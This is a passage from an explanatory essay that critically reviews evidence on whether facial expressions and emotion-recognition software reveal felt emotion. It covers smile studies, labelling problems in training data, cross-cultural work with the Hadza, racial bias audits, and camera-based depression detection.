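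For *Are smiles a sign of happiness*, Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols filmed 55 winners at Spain's under-23 judo championship in 2010. Certified coders examined the first seven seconds after each victory frame by frame, and eight of the 55 winners showed a Duchenne smile. A second study used commercial DVDs of international matches that had ended in an ippon, an instant win. Of the 119 winners, 25 showed a Duchenne smile within five seconds. Open mouths and lowered heads were far more common than these smiles. The researchers suggest that the fighters were out of breath, and that some were looking down to straighten their uniforms.

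The two sets of results may differ so much partly because Matsumoto and Willingham used 190 of the 2,735 pictures taken by a professional sports photographer, and good sports photographers tend to shoot when a face is expressive. Their fighters had also just won Olympic medals. Winning a medal can be only part of the explanation, though, because just 17 of the 49 gold-medal winners in the two video studies showed a Duchenne smile. The short recordings may also have mattered, since a fighter who started smiling ten seconds after the match would count as not smiling.

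Crivelli and colleagues argue that a smile is a tool for dealing with other people, not simply a sign of happiness. In their two studies, 31 of the 33 Duchenne smiles came while the winner was gesturing to the audience. They also cite Fernández-Dols and a colleague's earlier study of Olympic gold medallists at the awards ceremony. The medallists smiled up to 76% of the time while receiving their medals and greeting the crowd, but only 3% of the time during the national anthem. Those the researchers asked said they were about as happy throughout.

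The stronger conclusion, that happiness does not predict smiling at all, is less secure. Only 20 of the judo medallists filled in a questionnaire. Those with a Duchenne smile rated their happiness at 6.3 out of 7 on average, and the others at 5.3. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people a real one could easily go undetected. Across both studies, 31% of those who won a medal match showed a Duchenne smile, against 9% of those who won an earlier round. Crivelli and colleagues attribute this to the larger and louder audiences at medal matches, but the medallists may equally have been happier. Under either explanation, a smile detector would have found no smile on most of the winners.

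A 2024 study of competitive tennis, *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, supports both sides of this argument. The more intensely players felt an emotion after winning a point, the more likely observers were to see a positive expression. Each extra point on the intensity scale nearly doubled the odds, enough to raise a 25% chance of a visible expression to about 39%. But both observers saw a positive expression after only 31% of the points won. Negative expressions were more common, appearing after 57% of the points lost. The observers were looking for any positive or negative expression, which is a much easier test to meet than a specific set of facial movements.

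### What actors do with anger

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 portraits from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, in which actors responded to detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Without seeing the faces, 839 people read the scenarios and rated how much each one evoked 13 emotions. The researchers then assigned each scenario to the emotion with the highest typical rating. Anger was the largest group, with 128 scenarios.

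Three experts coded the faces by hand. Software was not an option, because certain action units came out systematically wrong when certified coders checked its output. The researchers then compared each face with the expected configuration, using a match score:

m = 2 × (action units in both) ÷ (action units in the actor's face + action units in the expected face)

In EMFACS, the expected face for anger has lowered brows (4), raised upper lids (5), tightened eyelids (7) and tightened lips (23). An actor who lowers his brows, tightens his eyelids and parts his lips (4 + 7 + 25) shares two units with it, so his score is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 4), or 0.57. Le Mau and colleagues counted scores of 0.4 or higher as a match. That threshold is generous, since this actor matches without raising his upper lids or tightening his lips.

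Even so, the typical score reached 0.4 for only four of the 13 emotions: happiness (0.50), fear and surprise (0.44 each), and awe (0.63), which had only two scenarios. According to the researchers, actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and only about half of all scowls occurred in those scenarios. In the most intense scenarios, faces were no closer to the expected ones and were less specific to each emotion, perhaps because these scenarios tended to evoke several emotions at once.

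Le Mau and colleagues describe their 30% as consistent with earlier findings about how often angry people scowl, but it is higher than the rates in the meta-analysis behind the 2019 review, which ran from .15 to .25 for the individual emotions. They use "specificity" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of scowls that belonged to anger scenarios, which is p(anger | scowl) for this collection of pictures. The scowl was informative, since it raised the probability of anger from 21%, the share of all the pictures that were of anger, to around 50%.

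Nobody measured what the actors felt, and a skilled actor may avoid the obvious face because it is obvious, so these results only show how professionals portray emotion. In experiments that Barrett and colleagues describe, untrained students heard a sentence, such as one about being insulted and very angry, and posed the face they thought they would make. For anger, fear and surprise, their faces came much closer to the expected configurations than people's faces do when they feel those emotions. The expected faces therefore seem to reflect fairly well what people believe about expressions.

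### A large effect by the standards of psychology

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the averages that Durán and Fernández-Dols calculated. They calculate that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality research. They also object to Durán and Fernández-Dols leaving within-person studies out of their main analyses and not counting studies of amusement as studies of happiness. Witkower and colleagues expect that including those studies would make the effects larger still.

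The objection about within-person studies is a good one, since Reisenzein and colleagues consider them the most informative kind. The strength of the objection about amusement depends on the question. Amusement is the emotion that shows most clearly on the face, so there is little reason to leave it out when asking whether positive emotions show there. But including it in the average would not make a scowl a better sign of anger, and the correction would help a firm that tests comedies on audiences more than it would help a border agency.

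Much of the remaining disagreement is over what "reliably" means. Witkower and colleagues mean that researchers can expect to find the association again, while Durán and Fernández-Dols mean that the face should usually appear when the emotion does. Both can be right. As of 2021, Le Mau and colleagues counted 131 results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants, and chance is not a plausible explanation for an association found repeatedly across that much evidence.

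*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analyzed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, recorded mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. It tested which differences in reported experience could be predicted from facial movements of any kind, rather than looking for one expected face per emotion. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of experience, even though people differed enormously in what they felt. So faces carry more information about emotion than the six classic configurations capture. This doesn't establish how much of that information is usable for a single person, because a prediction can beat chance across 45,000 reactions and still be wrong about most of them.

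### Why a real effect can fail to diagnose one person

The station example earlier assumed that 70% of angry people scowl. The production studies suggest a much lower rate. Suppose instead that 20% of angry people scowl, 5% of everyone else does, and 10% of the people in view are angry. All three figures are assumptions, though the first is in line with the meta-analyses. Bayes' theorem gives

p(anger | scowl) = (0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.020 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 0.31

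so a scowl means anger about 31% of the time. If only 1% of the others scowl, the figure rises to 0.020 ÷ 0.029, or about 69%. The same calculation is easier to see in a crowd of 1,000:

| | If 5% of others scowl | If 1% of others scowl |
|---|---|---|
| Angry people who scowl | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other people who scowl | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Share of scowls that mean anger | 31% | 69% |
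| Angry people the detector misses | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Looking for scowls misses four in five angry people. The absence of a scowl is also weak evidence that someone is calm, since it lowers the probability of anger only from 10% to between 8% and 9%.

Now suppose a psychologist studies the same behaviour in a laboratory, with 500 angry participants and 500 others. If 5% of the others scowl, she counts 100 scowls in the angry group and 25 in the other. Angry people scowl four times as often, a difference too large to put down to chance, and the result supports a theory that links scowling to anger. If only 1% of the others scowl, the counts are 100 and five, and the correlation between being angry and scowling is .31. That is close to the average that Witkower and colleagues call large, although their figure concerns the intensity of expressions and this one only whether a scowl occurred.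 Researchers can use an effect of this size to settle an argument about how emotions affect faces, and a film studio can use it to learn which of two scenes annoyed a thousand viewers more. But it isn't enough to tell reliably whether one man in a queue is angry.

For most expressions, nobody knows which column of the table is closer to the truth. Barrett and colleagues could not assess specificity overall because most published studies don't report the false-positive rate, meaning how often the configuration appears when the emotion is absent. The actors' portraits give a rough hint. If 30% of the 128 anger portraits show a scowl and the other 476 portraits include the same number of scowls, the false-positive rate is about 8%, which is worse than either column. However, portraits of actors in dramatic scenes are a poor guide to faces in a railway station. For a scowl to mean anger 90% of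 the time, with the other assumptions unchanged, no more than about one in 400 people who are not angry could be scowling at any moment for any reason, including bright sun.

### Passengers who felt unsafe

Engineers who design automated cars would like to know when a passenger feels unsafe without having to keep asking. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this could be done with a camera. Thirty-two people sat in a moving simulator of a self-driving car as it rounded a bend and stopped for a sign, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing in front. Throughout the drive, they turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10, while sensors on their fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The ratings confirmed that the brisker of two driving styles made people uncomfortable,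 especially when there was a pedestrian.

The researchers analyzed faces only from this most uncomfortable drive. They used a neural network trained on photographs labelled with emotions, and had usable results for 24 participants. The network labelled 15 of them neutral throughout. Of the other nine, it labelled eight happy and four surprised, with some showing both. Fear was never the dominant label for anyone, and it received 0.19% of the network's total confidence across all the video, less than any other emotion.

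The happy faces usually came after the pedestrian had crossed, so the researchers suspect they showed relief. Software in a car that classified such a smile as approval might mistake relief for enjoyment of the braking.

Technical problems could have affected these results. The camera sat above the screen, the light was poor, and some participants wore bulky eye-tracking glasses. The network was also known to be weak at recognizing fear. However, van Elburg and colleagues compared its output with the video and found no visible reactions that the software had missed. The software was mostly right about the faces, but they did not show what the passengers were reporting with the knob. People in a simulator also know that they can't be hurt, so they may have felt uneasy without being afraid, in which case fear was the wrong label to look for. Two earlier studies of automated driving had similar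 results. In one, software classified 31,180 images of passengers, 94.3% of them as neutral and none as fearful. In the other, with only eight participants, the software never detected fear.

Van Elburg and colleagues recommend skin conductance instead. On data held back for testing, a model that used only skin conductance came close to the knob rating 55.5% of the time, by a fairly lenient definition of close. A model that used only the car's acceleration did so 62.9% of the time, and one that used both did so 65.1% of the time. The comparison overstates how well acceleration works, because every participant experienced the same few drives, so the test drives were in effect already in the training data. Skin conductance also rises with motion sickness and mental effort, so it has a specificity problem too.

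## What the labels in the training data measure

Many emotion recognition systems, including the network that found almost no fear in the uncomfortable car passengers, learn from photographs that people have labelled with emotion words. Designers treat these labels as the correct answers, so what the trained system can measure depends on what the labellers were judging.

### How a training set is made

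AffectNet is one of the largest collections of labelled faces. To build it, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) entered 1,250 phrases in six languages, such as "furious young lady", into three search engines and kept more than a million pictures in which software found a face. Twelve annotators at the University of Denver then labelled 450,000 of these pictures. They could choose neutral, happy, sad, surprise, fear, disgust, anger or contempt, or mark the picture as none of these, uncertain or not a face. Most pictures had only one annotator because the budget was limited. The labels often differed from the emotion in the search phrase. Of the pictures found by searching for anger, the annotators labelled 12% angry and 30% happy.

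A network learns to reproduce the annotators' choices. It gives each emotion word a probability, and the training program usually computes a loss:

loss = −ln p(annotator's word)

If the annotator chose "angry" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The program then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. The calculation doesn't use what the person in the picture felt. If annotators label 60 of 100 nearly identical faces "angry" and the other 40 "sad", the average loss is lowest when the network gives "angry" 0.6 and "sad" 0.4. A perfectly trained network would therefore predict how often annotators choose each word.

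Researchers test the network on labelled pictures it was not trained on. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) lists accuracies of 66% for a leading model on AffectNet and 89% for another on RAF-DB, a similar collection. Each figure is the percentage of test pictures for which the model's answer matched the label, so it measures accuracy at predicting perceived emotion.

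The labels are uncertain even as a record of perceived emotion. Mollahosseini and colleagues had two annotators independently label 36,000 of the pictures, and the two agreed on 60.7% of them. When one annotator chose "happy", the other also chose it 80% of the time. When one chose "fear", the other chose "fear" 61% of the time and "surprise" 15% of the time.

These 36,000 pictures became the test set. When the two annotators disagreed, the researchers used the emotion in the search phrase if one annotator had chosen it, and otherwise picked one of the two labels at random. By their figures, they chose the "correct" label at random for about 28% of the test pictures.

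### When annotators disagree

Other collections have more votes for each face. DFEW contains 16,372 short film clips, each with votes from ten annotators who chose among seven words. To measure their agreement, *DFEW* (2020) uses a version of kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If annotators agree 80% of the time and chance would give 30%, κ is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.71. The DFEW paper reports a κ of 0.70 for the whole collection and cites it as evidence that the annotation is "of high quality". This κ is good evidence that the annotators use the words in similar ways. But because the clips come from films, they are agreeing about actors, as the theatre audience did about the weeping actress.

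Researchers usually reduce such votes to a single label. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) describes majority voting as still standard, although it often hides real disagreement. In about a quarter of the DFEW clips, no word received six of the ten votes. The standard test leaves these clips out, but a camera in a shop would also record customers whose faces are hard to read.

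*When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) examines the disagreement among annotators that a single label leaves out. If six annotators call a clip neutral and four call it sad, a model that answers "sad" gets no more credit than one that answers "angry". The researchers tested Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, on clips that had divided the annotators. Of its wrong answers, 62% matched a word that at least one annotator had chosen. To estimate how many matches would occur anyway because the model often confuses certain emotions, the researchers shuffled its wrong answers among comparable clips, and the rate fell to 43%. After they trained the model on DFEW, about 70% of its remaining errors on such clips matched an annotator's choice.

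Models like this are therefore better at imitating observers than their test scores suggest, but that does not make them better at detecting felt emotion, which Pandey and colleagues describe as unknown for these clips. The confidence scores can also mislead. In *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2026), four publicly available models became increasingly overconfident as annotators disagreed more.

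### Choosing from a short list

The dataset builders' procedure is similar to Ekman's, in which people match posed faces to a few emotion words. Psychologists call Ekman's method forced choice or choice-from-array. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis of 87 studies, 83 of which used only this method. People chose the expected word far more often than they would by chance, especially when the face belonged to someone from their own culture.

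An invented example shows how the list itself can raise agreement. A hundred people look at a scowl and say whatever comes to mind. Forty say "angry", and the other sixty say "concentrating", "puzzled", "in pain" or "tired". Another hundred, who would have given the same answers, have to choose from happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. If forty choose anger because they see it and another forty choose it as the closest word available, agreement rises from 40% to 80%, even though the second group sees the face the same way as the first.

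Barrett and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose other answers when offered them, calling a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" and a gasping face "pained". A list of answers also helps people who are unsure. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* points out that the list supplies the emotion concept and allows educated guessing. Someone who sees a person cackling can easily reject "anger", "sadness" and "boredom" and choose "amusement". Participants who label several faces can also match the remaining word to the remaining face. Choosing from a list can even make invented emotion categories with made-up expressions look universal.

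AffectNet's annotators could choose "none" for faces that looked, for example, sleepy, confused or focused, and they did so for 35,322 pictures. But Khan and Stinson describe the labelled collection as having only the eight main categories. A model that learns only those eight has to label a focused face as neutral, angry or something else on the list.

Free labelling, in which people use their own words, usually produces less agreement. Barrett and colleagues report that people in cities agree moderately on posed faces and weakly on spontaneous ones. In one large study, speakers of six languages named the emotions in 35 facial configurations. They associated 17 configurations with happiness and five with anger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each emotion has a single facial expression.

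It's also unclear whether people who label a face are trying to work out what the person feels or only how most people would describe such a face, as *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* suggests. The paper notes that people also report seeing emotions in neutral faces and even in printed letters, and agree about these roughly as much as they do about facial expressions.

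### What Hadza hunter-gatherers called the faces

If everyone recognizes the same expressions, people who have seen few Western films and photographs should still give those expressions the expected names. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this in northern Tanzania in 2016. The Hadza the researchers visited lived in small temporary camps and got most of their food by hunting and gathering. The researchers asked 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans to describe six posed faces in their own words. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who proposed the theory of constructed emotion, co-wrote the paper.

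On average, the Americans gave the expected emotion word or a synonym 73% of the time, and the Hadza 24%. The American figure is high for free labelling, so short lists can't explain all the agreement found in Western studies. The Hadza were most consistent about the smile, which 44% called happiness, and the scowl, which 65% called anger. Only 7% used a word for fear to describe the gasping face, and nobody used one for disgust to describe the wrinkled nose.

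The Hadza participants used their word for anger for other faces as well as the scowl. Eleven people used it for the pouting face that was supposed to show sadness, nine for the gasping face and seven for the wrinkled nose. Across all six faces, fewer than half of its uses were for the scowl, whereas the Americans used words for anger almost only for the scowl.

Many Hadza participants described what the face was doing instead of a feeling behind it. They said the smiling person was laughing or smiling (58%), or the pouting person was crying (42%). About half of all Hadza answers included an action, compared with 6% of American answers. Dataset builders who accept only emotion words would lose these answers. Similarly, when participants in the South Pacific said a woman was "just looking", some early researchers asked them for an emotion term.

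Vocabulary may explain part of the result. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of the Hadza language, and people with few emotion words may use the word for anger for several unpleasant states. Alternatively, the Hadza may express anger with a variety of faces. The smile was also the only pleasant face, so participants may have matched it to happiness just by telling pleasant from unpleasant.

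A second experiment tested that possibility. Participants heard a short story about an emotion and chose between two faces. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, 43 of 48 Hadza participants did better than chance. When the faces were matched for both pleasantness and arousal (how calm or excited they looked), only 28 did, though the Hadza as a group still beat chance.

Other research in small-scale societies is divided. Of 11 studies published between 2008 and this one, Gendron and colleagues count four as consistent with universal recognition, and three of those four used forced choice. The disagreements can matter in practice. For example, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the gasping "fear" face as a threat.

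### Posed pictures and unequal errors

Many of the people in the training pictures were probably posing. Khan and Stinson examined 381 pictures from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, two datasets that are supposed to show faces "in the wild". They counted a picture as posed if it showed a smile without raised cheeks, a recognizable actor in a scene, a plain studio background, or a person looking straight at the camera under bright artificial light. By these rules, 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample were posed.

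These percentages are rough. The rules would miss a deliberate smile with raised cheeks, and someone in front of a plain wall may be truly amused. Khan and Stinson also sampled each emotion label equally, while the full collections contain far more happy faces. Still, posing is clearly common in both samples.

Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, compared 24 collections and found that only four were designed to capture spontaneous expressions. In many of the others, actors made faces on request, so the label records an instruction. The researchers trained two kinds of network on each collection and tested them on all 24. These are some of the average F1 scores:

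| Training collection | Kind of expression | Tested on the same collection | Tested on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaFD | Posed | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| FACES | Posed | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| AffectNet | Mixed, from the web | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| BioVidEmo | Spontaneous | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| ElderReact | Spontaneous | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The networks that scored 0.98 did much worse on pictures from other collections, so a buyer who saw only that score would overestimate the product. Scores on spontaneous expressions were low partly because those collections consist of video and the researchers used only a few still frames from each clip. Variety in the training pictures seems to help, since networks trained on AffectNet did best on unfamiliar collections despite its noisy labels. Across all the collections, 55% of the pictures showed people aged 20 to 40 and only 7% showed people over 60. Where the researchers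 could find information on ethnicity, most people were white.

Khan and Stinson also tested how two models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, treated people of different races. They ran both on FairFace, a collection of faces that observers have labelled by apparent race, and examined 2,650 of the results. Among the people whom the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 56% of the white people were smiling or had a neutral face (23% smiling, 33% neutral), compared with 84% of the Black people (33% smiling, 51% neutral).

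Khan and Stinson conclude that the models were more likely to give smiling people a negative label if they were not white. Their figures don't show this, because they give the share of negatively labelled people who were smiling, not the share of smiling people who received a negative label. If the Black people in FairFace smiled more often, a larger share of their negative labels would go to smiling faces even if the models treated every smile alike. The figures do show that a negative label was less reliable when the face was Black, which is reason enough for a security service not to act on these labels.

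The cause is uncertain. Only 4% of the people in the sampled training pictures had the darkest skin tones, too few for Khan and Stinson to test whether the annotators had been biased. If they were, the models would learn the bias, and a test that used the same annotators' labels would count biased answers as correct.

### Expert labels for people who do not exist

In *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) tried two possible solutions to these problems: better annotators and a longer list of words. They drew up 40 categories, including bitterness, relief, doubt and fatigue, and used image generators to make more than 200,000 faces, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited 13 annotators with psychology degrees. For the main test set of 2,500 pictures, four of these experts rated each face from 0 to 7 on all 40 categories.

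The experts agreed very little. Kappa, in a version that gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.20 between pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate, but it is only "slight" on the scale used for DFEW. Another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 0.19. It reached 0.58 for elation and 0.46 for anger, but was slightly below zero for interest, concentration and contemplation. Forty fine distinctions are harder to agree on than seven broad ones, so these scores aren't directly comparable with DFEW's. Still, the low agreement suggests that expertise can't make up for information missing from a single picture of a face.

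Schuhmann and colleagues also trained a model whose agreement with the experts was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. They describe this as human-expert-level performance, but the experts agreed so little that matching them is a modest standard. Matching them also doesn't show that the model identifies feelings accurately, because the people in the pictures don't exist.

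Schuhmann and colleagues concede much of this, writing that agreement with annotators "does not necessarily equate to genuine emotional understanding". Their model may imitate human judgements by using statistical regularities in the pictures, without understanding the emotional state. They think real understanding would probably require knowledge of the context, the causes and the person's own experience. They also suggest that systems should estimate a range of plausible emotions instead of choosing one label.

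### Testing observer-trained models on self-reports

If observers' labels were a good substitute for felt emotion, a model trained on them should also predict what people say they feel. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested this with models that used recorded speech and its transcripts, not faces, so the results are stronger evidence about the labels than about systems that read faces.

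The researchers trained models on MSP-Podcast, 237 hours of conversation labelled by listeners, and tested them on two other collections rated by both observers and speakers. In MuSE, people spoke for about two minutes and rated their own state straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and later rated themselves while watching the recordings.

The ratings covered valence, meaning how negative or positive the state was, and activation, meaning how calm or excited. The researchers compared predictions with ratings using the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

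CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ ÷ [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²]

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, the σs are the standard deviations of the predictions and the ratings, and the μs are their averages. A CCC of 1 means the predictions and ratings are identical, and 0 means no agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC is lower when predictions follow the ratings but are always too high. If every prediction is exactly one standard deviation above its rating, ρ is 1 but the CCC is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

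These are some of the results for the models trained only on listeners' labels:

| Test | Model's input | CCC with observers | CCC with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | Sound | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | Words | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | Sound | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | Sound | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In MuSE, the sound model predicted fairly well how excited speakers seemed to others, but almost nothing about how excited they said they were. The score for valence, or how positive or negative an emotion is, fell less between others' ratings and speakers' own, but still by about half. A person may feel agitated while speaking steadily, but people often reveal in words whether an experience was good or bad.

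The models may have done about as well as their training labels allowed. The observers' ratings, averaged over each MuSE monologue, also agreed poorly with the speaker's own rating, with a CCC of 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for activation. Timing may explain part of the gap, because observers rated segments of about 12 seconds while speakers gave one rating for the whole monologue. The drop isn't limited to speech, since *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) also reports one for a vision-language model used to observe people working with a robot.

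A language model's valence predictions matched speakers' own ratings much more closely when the passage mattered to the speaker. The researchers had the model rate this personal significance from 1 to 5, considering, for instance, whether the passage concerned a real event in the speaker's life or something hypothetical. For passages rated 5, its valence predictions reached a CCC of 0.8 with the speakers' ratings in MuSE and 0.7 in IEMOCAP. For passages rated 1 or 2, the CCC was near zero in MuSE and about 0.25 in IEMOCAP.

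So outside judgements can come close to self-reports when people talk about things that matter to them. But the passages that the language model rated as significant may be the ones that were easiest for it to interpret. The researchers checked only a tenth of its significance ratings for obvious errors, and they call for expert ratings in future work. The predictions also relied on people's words, which a system that analyses only faces doesn't have.

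Self-reports are also an imperfect standard. The IEMOCAP speakers rated themselves while watching the recordings, which may have led them to judge themselves as an observer would. El-Tawil and colleagues think this probably helps explain why self-reports matched observers' ratings better in IEMOCAP than in MuSE. Random error in self-reports also limits what any model can achieve. If only 60% of the variation in the ratings reflected how the speakers felt, a model that knew their feelings exactly would reach a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77. Errors of that size could explain a modest drop, but error alone could explain a CCC of 0.03 only if the ratings were almost entirely noise.

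### When appearance is what matters

For some purposes, perceived emotion is the right thing to measure. An animator who wants an avatar to look amused needs to know how viewers will read its face, and the avatar has no feelings of its own to measure. Schuhmann and colleagues list legible avatars as one of their aims. Someone rehearsing a speech might want to know whether they look nervous, regardless of how they feel. Khan and Stinson recommend that designers present emotion recognition as a way to read the signals people intend to send, and consider it much better suited to communication than to security.

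For these uses, agreement with observers is a proper test of accuracy, as long as the observers resemble the people who will see the face. An animator would learn little from annotators in Denver about how viewers in Tanzania will read a character's expression. A call centre that wants to know how its staff come across on video could ask a panel of its customers to label some recordings, then check whether the software predicts their labels. Passing this test would not justify a manager in telling an employee that she had been angry, because the labels record how she looked to customers rather than what she felt.

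## From a passing expression to a mood

A manager who can't tell from one video call what an employee feels might hope to learn more from a month of calls. She would then be looking for a mood rather than an emotion. A mood that lasts for days may not show at any given moment. Someone who has been low all week can still laugh at a joke, and he probably looks at his screen with the same blank face as his colleagues for most of the day. If a mood affects the face at all, it does so by making some expressions more or less frequent, and software can only detect this by sampling the face many times.

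### What averaging can fix

Suppose a man scowls 5% of the time in an ordinary week and 8% of the time in an irritable one. A camera that samples his face 100 times a week will record about five scowls in the ordinary week and eight in the irritable one, but chance can easily move either count by two or three. With 2,000 samples a week, the expected counts are 100 and 160, and chance typically moves them by only 10 or 12, so the two weeks are easy to tell apart.

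More generally, suppose each reading is the sum of the person's mood m, a constant bias b and random noise of typical size σ. The average of n independent readings is then

m + b + (noise of typical size σ ÷ √n)

Averaging a hundred readings cuts the noise to a tenth if the readings are independent. A camera that takes 25 frames a second collects 2,000 frames in 80 seconds, but a single scowl could fill many of them.

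Averaging does not remove the bias. Imagine a woman whose mouth turns down at rest, so that the software rates her mood 10 points too low on a 100-point scale. A single reading may be off by another 20 points in either direction, and a sensible manager would ignore it. The average of 400 independent readings looks much more trustworthy, but it is still 10 points too low, give or take one. Comparing each score with her usual one would cancel the bias only while it stayed the same. New glasses, a different desk lamp or a month of difficult spreadsheet work could change it, and the software would report that as a change of mood.

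Researchers can also mistake differences between people for changes within one person. *A novel approach to depression detection using POV glasses and machine learning* reports that patients with major depression smiled for less time than healthy people while being interviewed by clinicians wearing camera glasses. Chen and Huang (2026) observe in *Multimodal behavioral phenotyping for depressive-spectrum classification and severity estimation* that research on detecting depression often stops at sorting patients from healthy people. A program trained on such a comparison might learn that people who smile less than 5% of the time are usually patients. It would always flag a man who has never smiled much, and miss a cheerful woman whose smiling dropped from 20% of the time to 10% during a terrible month.

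### Photographs of 177 people with depression

*MoodCapture* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) followed 177 Americans with a clinical diagnosis of major depression through better and worse days. All had agreed to let a phone app photograph them. Three times a day for 90 days, the app asked about their symptoms, mostly over the previous four hours. When they reached the statement "I have felt down, depressed, or hopeless", the front camera took up to five photos. Participants did not know when the photos would be taken, and the only sign was a green dot at the top of the screen.

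The questions came from the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire with eight items. Participants answered each item on a scale from 0 to 100, for a total of 0 to 800. The researchers counted any total above 334 as depression. After removing inattentive answers, they had 110,272 labeled photos.

These labels are self-reports rather than observers' judgements, but they measure depression, and low mood is only one of its symptoms. Someone who reports no sadness or loss of interest can still score 360 by answering 60 on each of the other six items, such as sleep, appetite, tiredness and concentration.

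Nepal and colleagues trained models to predict whether the person in a photo was above or below the cut-off when it was taken. One was a neural network that analysed the whole photo. Others used OpenFace measurements and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers tested each model on people whose photos were not used to train it, because a model could otherwise recognize a participant and repeat her usual label.

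Because 67% of the photos had the label "depressed", a program that always gave that answer would be right 67% of the time. Nepal and colleagues therefore reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of depressed photos that the model gets right and the share of other photos that it gets right. Guessing gives 0.5. They also reported the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the ordinary correlation between the yes-or-no labels and the model's yes-or-no answers. These are some of their results:

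| What the model used | Balanced accuracy | MCC | Average error in the score (0–800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and time spent on the survey | 0.52 | 0.03 | 138.18 |
| The whole photo | 0.61 | 0.03 | 137.19 |
| 3D landmarks | 0.60 | 0.14 | 130.31 |
| Head pose | 0.55 | 0.11 | 131.01 |
| Gaze | 0.55 | 0.10 | 132.57 |
| 2D landmarks | 0.53 | 0.05 | 132.62 |
| Action units | 0.54 | 0.06 | 133.34 |

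The first row is the baseline, which saw no face. The image network in the second row has the highest balanced accuracy, but its two classification scores are hard to reconcile. If B is the balanced accuracy, p the share of photos with the label "depressed" and q the share that the model calls depressed, then

MCC = (2B − 1) × √[p(1 − p) ÷ q(1 − q)]

With B at 0.61 and p at 0.67, the MCC can't be lower than about 0.21, whatever q is. The figures for 3D landmarks are also slightly inconsistent, since their MCC should be at least 0.19. The researchers may have averaged the two measures over different groupings of the photos, but they don't comment on the mismatch.

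Even at face value, a balanced accuracy of 0.60 is low. A model at that level might be right about 60% of the depressed photos and 60% of the others, so it would be right less often overall than a model that always answered "depressed". Its "depressed" answers would be right 76% of the time in this collection, but only about 14% of the time in a population where 10% of people were above the cut-off.

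On the questionnaire's usual 24-point scale, the errors in the last column are about 4.1 points for the baseline and 3.9 for the landmark model. Each participant's scores typically varied around that person's own average by about 3.1 points (102 on the 800-point scale). Always guessing the person's average, without using the photos, would therefore have given an average error of no more than about 3.1 points, well below the landmark model's. This would require earlier questionnaires from that person, which the landmark model did not have. Still, much of the variation in the scores was between people, and Nepal and colleagues do not report how well any model followed one person's ups and downs.

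Averaging predictions across photos could help in principle. If a model had an independent 60% chance of being right about each of 25 photos, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time. But the study had only three or four usable photos per questionnaire, all from a single burst, so a model that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the next.

### What else the landmarks may encode

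The landmark model's small advantage may not come from facial expression. Head pose, which describes only where the head is and which way it points, had the second-best MCC and the second-lowest error of the landmark and movement measures. Action units, the only set designed to describe expressions, had the largest error. The 2D landmarks mark the same points as the 3D ones but did little better than the baseline at classification.

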